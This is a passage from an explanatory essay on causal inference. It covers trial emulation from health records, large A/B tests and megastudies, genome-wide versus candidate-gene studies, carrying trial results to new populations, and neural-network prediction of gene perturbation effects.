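| Outcome | Which event counts, and which records reveal it | Clinical, and how hospitals keep records |
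| Causal contrast | Whether to estimate the effect of starting the treatment or of staying on it | The decision that the study should inform |
| Analysis | How to calculate the effect | Methods |

A treatment strategy can be a rule instead of a fixed dose. With epoetin, for example, doctors adjust the dose after each blood test. When handling treatment assignment, the analyst still has to assume that the records contain every important confounder, and writing a protocol does not make that more likely.

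A study of Chinese health records, *Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes* (2026), shows how much medical detail the first step involves. Its researchers modelled their protocol on an existing trial, CONFIDENCE. Patients needed a certain level of kidney function, no more than 4.8 millimoles of potassium per litre of blood, and at least a month on a stable dose of a standard blood pressure drug, which the researchers inferred from consecutive prescriptions. A programmer without medical training could apply these rules but would not have known to write them. The potassium limit is there because finerenone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so doctors avoid giving it to people whose potassium is already high. An analyst with no trial to copy has to work out such rules with someone who treats the disease.

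Follow-up requires less medical knowledge, but mistakes here can ruin a study. Eligibility, treatment assignment and the counting of outcomes should all begin on the same day. If an analyst counts patients as treated when they collected a drug at any time in the year after diagnosis, anyone who died before collecting it counts as untreated, which makes the drug look better at preventing death than it is. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, 70 per cent of which had at least one bias that the researchers had introduced through the study's design.

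The 2025 TARGET guideline is a checklist of 21 items for researchers to report when they emulate a trial. PLOS Medicine asked authors to follow it in October 2025 (Lumbard, 2025, *Raising the bar for causal inference*). The checklist makes weak choices easier to see, but a study can report every item and still be biased. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) warns against using the checklist to judge a study's quality. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because no analysis of existing records can reproduce random assignment or keep patients from knowing which treatment they got.

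### Thirty-two trials and three insurance databases

RCT-DUPLICATE is the most systematic test of this approach. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the project imitated 32 drug trials using three American databases of insurance claims. The trials covered diabetes, heart disease, blood clots, asthma and several other conditions. For each trial, the team translated the protocol into claims codes, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and publicly registered its plan before comparing the two groups' outcomes. Insurers have no records of people taking placebos, so for placebo-controlled trials the team usually compared the drug with another that should not affect the outcome. Choosing that other drug takes clinical knowledge, because doctors must also prescribe it to similar patients.

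Adjustment often brought estimates much closer to trial results. The LEADER trial found a hazard ratio of 0.87 for serious heart problems and strokes among patients taking a diabetes drug. The estimate from the insurance claims was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

| | All trials | 16 trials imitated closely | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between database and trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
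| Same verdict on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The correlation of 0.82 depends heavily on one trial, RECORD1, which tested a blood thinner after hip replacement. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.25 and the database gave 0.17, both far lower than in any other pair. Without RECORD1, the correlation between the hazard ratios in the paper is only about 0.52. The team also saw the results before deciding which trials it had imitated closely. This may have made the difference between those trials and the others look larger.

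Some of the disagreements were serious. In the IMPACT trial, an inhaler reduced flare-ups of a chronic lung disease by 15 per cent, but the database study suggested that it increased them by 13 per cent. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for reasons in 29 of the pairs. Three differences between the trials and the database studies accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance:

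- Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record individual drugs.
- Some trials made patients stop an existing drug when they joined, so the results mixed the effect of the new drug with the effect of losing the old one.
- Some drugs take a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking them sooner.

If this explanation is right, many of the database studies correctly answered a slightly different question from the trials. But Heyard and colleagues chose these three differences from ten candidates by comparing 1,024 combinations. With only 29 pairs of studies, part of the pattern may be coincidence. The explanation also depends on knowing how doctors prescribe drugs and how patients take them, which the insurance claims do not show.

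A wider review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. It compared 106 emulations with their trials, including surgery and medical devices as well as drugs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. These figures reflect a July 2026 correction that, among other changes, removed a comparison that had partly used the trial's own data.

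Emulations and trials gave similar results on average in this review, but that does not help a doctor who has to rely on one study. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* summarises 29 earlier reviews, which also found little average difference. Yet in 17.6 per cent of the comparisons, observational studies and trials gave estimates in opposite directions that differed by a statistically significant amount.

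### Why agreement can mislead

Analysts make dozens of choices when they emulate a trial, such as which codes count as a heart attack. If they already know the trial's result, they may favour choices that reproduce it, even unintentionally, and may not publish an emulation that doesn't match it. All the emulations in Wang and colleagues' review came after the trials they copied, and only 35 per cent of the studies had a public protocol. The 2008 reanalysis of hormone therapy also came six years after the trial.

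RCT-DUPLICATE registered its plans, and for two trials it published protocols and produced estimates before the trial results were public. Both estimates agreed with the trial results. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the estimated hazard ratio was 0.91 and the trial found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared prostate cancer drugs, the estimate was 1.35 and the trial found 1.28. But the uncertainty range for the PRONOUNCE trial result was 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any reasonable estimate would have agreed with it.

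Two successes are not much evidence, and older studies published before the trials were less accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Lars Hemkens and others of 16 such cases, all with death as the outcome. The observational studies made the treatments look better than the later trials did, by a factor of 1.31 on average. Most of those studies did not use the target trial approach, so their errors may come from poor design as well as from not knowing the trial results.

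Database estimates can also differ from trial results because the two often cover different people. Two emulations in the 2026 review used records of American veterans to study treatments for narrowed neck arteries. In these records 98.8 per cent of patients were men, compared with 66 per cent in the trial. If a treatment works differently in men and women, the results could differ and both be correct.

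The choice of questions also makes agreement more likely. Companies and public funders pay for trials when they have reason to think a treatment works and a few years of follow-up will show it. The RCT-DUPLICATE team then selected trials whose most important confounders it could measure in insurance claims, and dropped a trial if matching could not balance them. The Facebook researchers did not choose experiments this way, and their estimates were much further from the truth. Facebook also gives the treatment to people it expects to have the outcome, while a doctor choosing between two similar drugs may decide by habit or price.

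People need observational estimates most for questions that no trial has answered. The results of RCT-DUPLICATE are a good guide to the accuracy of those estimates only if the records reflect doctors' reasons for prescribing as well as they did in its 16 closest imitations of trials. Judging this requires knowledge of how doctors choose between the treatments, because claims record the prescription but not the reason for it.

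## Do large-scale experiments make expert causal knowledge unnecessary?

An organisation that could run thousands of its own randomised experiments might not need anyone who understands what causes the outcomes it studies. Hospitals can rarely do this, but a website can show a new design to half its visitors at almost no cost, and a laboratory can reduce the activity of hundreds of genes in one study.

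### Why a coin toss can replace a causal graph

An analyst of hospital records has to know why doctors prescribed a drug. In an experiment a coin toss decides, and nothing about a patient can influence the coin. Frail patients are as likely to get the drug as healthy ones, and so are patients with an illness that nobody has discovered yet. With Y¹ again standing for a patient's outcome with the treatment,

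Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Y¹ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Y¹ = 1)

The first step holds because a treated patient's outcome is, by definition, the outcome with the treatment. The second holds because the coin flip makes the treated patients a random sample of everyone in the study. The same reasoning applies to the untreated patients, so the difference between the groups equals the average causal effect, apart from sampling error.

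In Bareinboim's example with four kinds of patient, a useful treatment looked useless in the records because the only kind who would have benefited never took it. If a coin flip had decided who was treated, each kind would have split evenly between the treated and untreated groups. Three quarters of the treated patients and half of the untreated would then have recovered, and that difference is the true effect.

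Hernán and colleagues call randomisation the best way to rely less on causal knowledge. They add that an experiment can measure an effect without explaining it.

Randomisation leaves only sampling error, so more data help with a causal question as much as they do with prediction. If 10 per cent of visitors click a button and a new colour would raise that to 10.1 per cent, a test needs about 1.4 million visitors per colour to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large website can run that test without a theory of how colour affects clicks.

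### Ideas that fail the test

Companies call this kind of experiment an *A/B test*. By 2017 Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google were each running more than 10,000 a year. These tests also show how well people who know a product can tell what will improve it. They check experts' beliefs about the effects of a change, whereas Meehl and Dawes had compared experts' forecasts with formulas.

Microsoft's Bing team (2013) reported that fewer than a third of ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the share was even lower at Bing. Dmitriev (2016) reports in slides on Microsoft's experiments that about a third of the ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did significant harm. GrowthBook, which sells software for A/B tests, lists success rates of 15 per cent for Bing and 10 per cent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Ronny Kohavi, a former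 vice-president at Airbnb and Microsoft, puts Airbnb's failure rate at 92 per cent in an interview quoted on Lenny Distilled.

Teams also overlook good ideas. Nobody had expected much from one change to Bing before it was tested, but it raised revenue by 12 per cent, or more than 100 million dollars a year in the United States alone. It was the most profitable idea in Bing's history.

Some of these failures are weak evidence of poor judgement. Engineers at Bing had already made many of the obvious improvements, and a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a small effect. But the third of tested features at Microsoft that did harm is hard to excuse. Teams build features they believe in, yet the features that had a clear effect were as likely to be bad as good.

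Good judgement about which ideas to test still makes experiments more reliable. If a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work, a standard test will detect about 80 of those. It will also show a significant improvement by chance for about 22 of the 900 that don't, so 22 per cent of the apparent successes are false. If a third of the ideas work, the false share falls to about 6 per cent. GrowthBook makes this calculation and notes that Microsoft got its higher success rate by working hard to refine ideas before testing them.

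### Gym visits and failed forecasts

Behavioural scientists have tried the same approach on exercise. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, describe a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time on one sample, with one measure of success. According to *Megastudies*, a review of the method's possible use for vaccination, 30 scientists from 15 US universities designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise and tested them on 61,293 members of a fitness chain.

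*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one gave people a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent of the programmes, or about four, still had a measurable effect after the four-week programmes ended, and chance alone would produce one or two. Impartial judges failed to forecast which programmes would work best.

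The judges could not have predicted the results perfectly, because the results depended partly on chance. Even if all 54 programmes had worked equally well, the best would have appeared about 2.3 standard errors better than the average. The judges' failure is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a programme by asking experts. The scientists who designed the programmes did better, and nearly half of their ideas worked, at least for a while.

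### Genes chosen for good reasons

Researchers looking for the genetic causes of depression had much more theory to go on than web designers do. For decades, they began with genes they expected to matter. *Blood-based gene expression signatures of medication-free outpatients with major depressive disorder* describes how they chose genes involved in chemical signalling between nerve cells, the body's response to stress and the growth of new nerve cells. Researchers have linked more than 100 of these *candidate genes* to depression.

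In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in very large samples and found little evidence that any of them was related to it, according to *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*. That paper's own study of a different set of genes also had null results.

A *genome-wide association study* starts without a hypothesis about which genes matter. Researchers test a million or more common variants, one at a time, to see whether each is more frequent in people with the illness. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing a million variants unrelated to the illness would produce about 50,000 false findings, so geneticists accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. Kamran, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Major Depressive Disorder*, report that large studies of this kind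 have found hundreds of places in the genome associated with depression. Such findings generally replicate in new samples.

The older method failed because the effect of each variant is tiny. Suppose 15 per cent of people without a variant become depressed, and 15.5 per cent of people with it. A study of 1,000 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about 4.5 points, so a significant result is probably a fluke or a large exaggeration. Detecting the half-point difference at the genome-wide threshold takes about 400,000 people in each group. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, makes a similar criticism of studies that searched for candidate genes affecting the response to exercise. These studies often reported large effects from modest samples, and the researchers had many possible analyses to choose from.

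The theories were partly right. The same review says that the variants found by genome-wide studies involve nerve cells and the connections between them, as biologists would expect. However, the experts could not name the genes.

### Inheritance as an experiment

Genome-wide studies use observational data, but the way people inherit genes removes much of the confounding. Each parent has two copies of nearly every gene and passes on one of them more or less at random, so which variants a child gets from those parents is much like random assignment to a treatment. Depression also cannot change the DNA a person was born with, so the illness cannot have caused the variant.

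Genetic variants are assigned at random only within families. Imagine a country with two equally large ethnic groups. In one, 20 per cent of people carry a certain variant and 8 per cent have depression. In the other, 60 per cent carry it, and poverty raises the rate of depression to 12 per cent. Across the country, 11 per cent of carriers and 9.3 per cent of other people have depression, even though the variant has no effect on it. Geneticists reduce this problem by estimating people's ancestry from the rest of their genome and adjusting for it. Comparing siblings is better still, because they have the same parents and inherit different variants only by chance.

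Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to the child together, so an association identifies a region but not necessarily the variant responsible. Biologists then have to work out which gene in the region matters and what it does.

Even a genetic variant with a proven effect is a poor guide to treatment, because it has a small effect from conception onwards, while a drug has a larger effect for a few months or years. Some researchers use variants as instruments, for example by treating a variant that raises cholesterol as if it were an experiment on cholesterol. This works only if the variant affects the outcome solely through the trait being studied. Many genes do several things, so judging whether this condition holds requires knowledge of the biology.

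### What an experiment leaves open

An experiment can only compare options that somebody has thought of. The gym study found that small rewards for returning worked well, but a scientist had to suggest them first.

Someone also has to choose the measure of success. If a search engine measured success by the number of searches, it would favour bad results, because people search again when they don't find an answer. Kohavi says the measure has to be "causally predictive of the lifetime value of the user". A two-week test cannot show whether more clicks now lead to more loyal customers in five years, so the company has to rely on a causal belief or run a much longer experiment.

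Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 54 gym programmes had about 1,135 participants each, so testing all 1,431 pairs with equally large groups would take about 1.6 million people. An analyst can avoid this by assuming that the effects of two programmes add up, but that is a claim about how people behave. Two rewards might work no better than one, for example.

People in an experiment can also affect each other. A taxi company might offer a discount to a random half of its customers on an evening when every driver is busy. The customers with the discount take 550 rides and the others 450. The discount appears to raise rides by 22 per cent, but if everyone got it, the drivers would still complete only 1,000 rides. The company could randomise the discount by city instead, but it would know to do this only if somebody had realised that customers compete for drivers. It would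 also have far fewer units to compare, and so more sampling error.

Hernán and colleagues point out that in the complex systems that health and social scientists study, randomised experiments are often infeasible, too slow or unethical. For example, it would be unethical to run a trial that told pregnant women to smoke.

### Carrying a result to other people

An experiment measures the average effect in the people who took part. Suppose a trial finds that a heart drug lowers the risk of death by 1 percentage point in people under 65 and by 6 points in older people. In the trial, 80 per cent of the participants were under 65, so the average benefit was

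0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 points

A region where only 30 per cent of the patients are under 65 wants to know what the drug would do there. An analyst can keep the two effects and change the weights:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5 points

In general, the estimate for the new population is

Σ (effect in group z in the trial) × (share of group z in the new population)

The calculation assumes that people of the same age benefit equally in both places. Suppose that half of the region's older patients take another medicine that blocks the drug completely. The older group's average benefit is then 3 points instead of 6, and the drug's overall benefit in the region is

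0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 points

If nobody in the trial took the other medicine, an analyst could not detect the problem from the trial's data. A trial with a million participants would estimate the 1 and the 6 more precisely but would not show whether they apply elsewhere. A pharmacologist who knows how the two medicines interact could warn the analyst. With random assignment, the analyst doesn't need to know why people got the treatment, but applying the result in a new place requires knowing what changes the treatment's effect.

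Reweighting also cannot estimate effects for kinds of people who were absent from the experiment. Everyone in the gym study had already joined a gym, so reweighting its data cannot show how the rewards would affect people who have never joined one.

Experimental results may not hold in a new setting, and the best response is to run the experiment again there. A website that opens in a new country can repeat its tests instead of assuming that its old results still apply. Expert knowledge is most valuable for applying old results to a new setting when another experiment would be slow, expensive or impossible.

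### Predicting the experiments nobody has done

Cell biology is a good test of these limits because biologists can use CRISPR to intervene on cells at a scale impossible with people. But humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. For a prediction contest, the non-profit Arc Institute measured around 1,000 cells per gene (*Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*). At that rate, testing every pair in one cell type would take about 200 billion cells.

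Researchers have therefore trained neural networks on millions of cells to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. In one test, the networks learned from cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and of 62 pairs of those genes, then predicted the results for another 62 pairs.

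The baseline for the networks was a formula that adds up the separate effects of two genes. If a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is normally 5, rises to 7 when gene A is turned up and falls to 4 when gene B is, the formula predicts 7 + 4 − 5 = 6 when both are turned up. Every network made substantially larger errors than this formula. The formula was hard to beat partly because, across all 124 pairs, only about 4 per cent of the measurements differed clearly from the sum. Biologists most need a model to find these exceptions, but no network found them better than a rule that predicts no change.

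For genes missing from their training data, the networks also did not consistently predict effects better than simple methods, such as one that predicts the average response for every gene. The most accurate method was a linear formula that used experiments on the same genes in another type of cell. Learning from millions of untouched cells helped only a little. Data from interventions were therefore more useful than a much larger quantity of observational data, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

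*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reached a similar result at the drug company Pfizer, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, considers the matter undecided because neural networks do better on some other measures of accuracy.

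How well the models appear to perform depends heavily on the measure. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, three of them simple baselines. On cell types less like those in the training data, the overall correlation between predicted and measured changes fell by only 3 per cent, but the models identified 21 per cent fewer of the 50 most affected genes. For pairs of genes, all the models found fewer than a fifth of the 50 most affected genes on average, even when both genes had appeared in the training data.

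### Results from late 2026

Arc Institute made its second contest harder by asking contestants to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell lines for which they had seen only untouched cells. They could use any other data. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) explains that many important cells are difficult or impossible to experiment on, such as rare types and cells that do not multiply outside the body. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response for every gene, and 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment.

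Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won the Arc virtual cell contest with the help of its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of gene experiments (Illumina, 2026). DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Illumina's score as 0.44. Two independent researchers calling themselves FlowState came second with 0.33, using 222 public datasets from 128 studies. They spent much of their effort making the datasets comparable, so that differences between laboratories would not be mistaken for differences between cells.

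The top five teams all started from measurements of the same genes in other cell lines and adjusted them. They could do this because other researchers had already turned down nearly all of the 300 genes in earlier experiments. Even Xaira Therapeutics, which came third and had trained a neural network on more than 37 million cells, combined the network's predictions with earlier measurements. The winners of the CausalBench contest had also relied mostly on experimental results.

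This approach works to the extent that cells respond alike, and relying on that assumption is its weakness, as in the heart drug example. For the ten leading models in an earlier round of the contest, the predicted responses to turning down the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55. The models had learned what cells have in common much better than what makes each type different. They also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically changed a few dozen others significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500.

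People without a laboratory can now make some progress with this method. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the contest for 34 days, at a cost of about 7,700 dollars. Their entry scored 0.22 and placed 102nd out of 807 teams. The largest improvement came after a researcher noticed that one of the six parts of the score had been stuck at zero. Interpreting results for the agents in this way helped them more than suggesting methods did.

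*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the strongest evidence that neural networks can do better than predicting the average response. CellGemma is a language model trained on 564 million cells and then on the results of nearly 16,000 interventions, including drugs. It learned to predict only how each response differs from the average. Across 32 tests, it captured 49 per cent of the signal that a model could capture given the noise in the experiments, compared with 33 per cent for predicting the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar scope.

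CellGemma uses biologists' knowledge, because its inputs include known relationships between genes, written as sentences. Biologists also chose the problem for its first laboratory test. Some thyroid tumours carry too little GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells need to recognise and kill the tumour cells. CellGemma screened 15,000 compounds for ones that might raise GPNMB levels. The researchers tested some that were not in its training data and found several that raised GPNMB levels and helped the immune cells kill tumour cells, though their effectiveness varied between cell lines.
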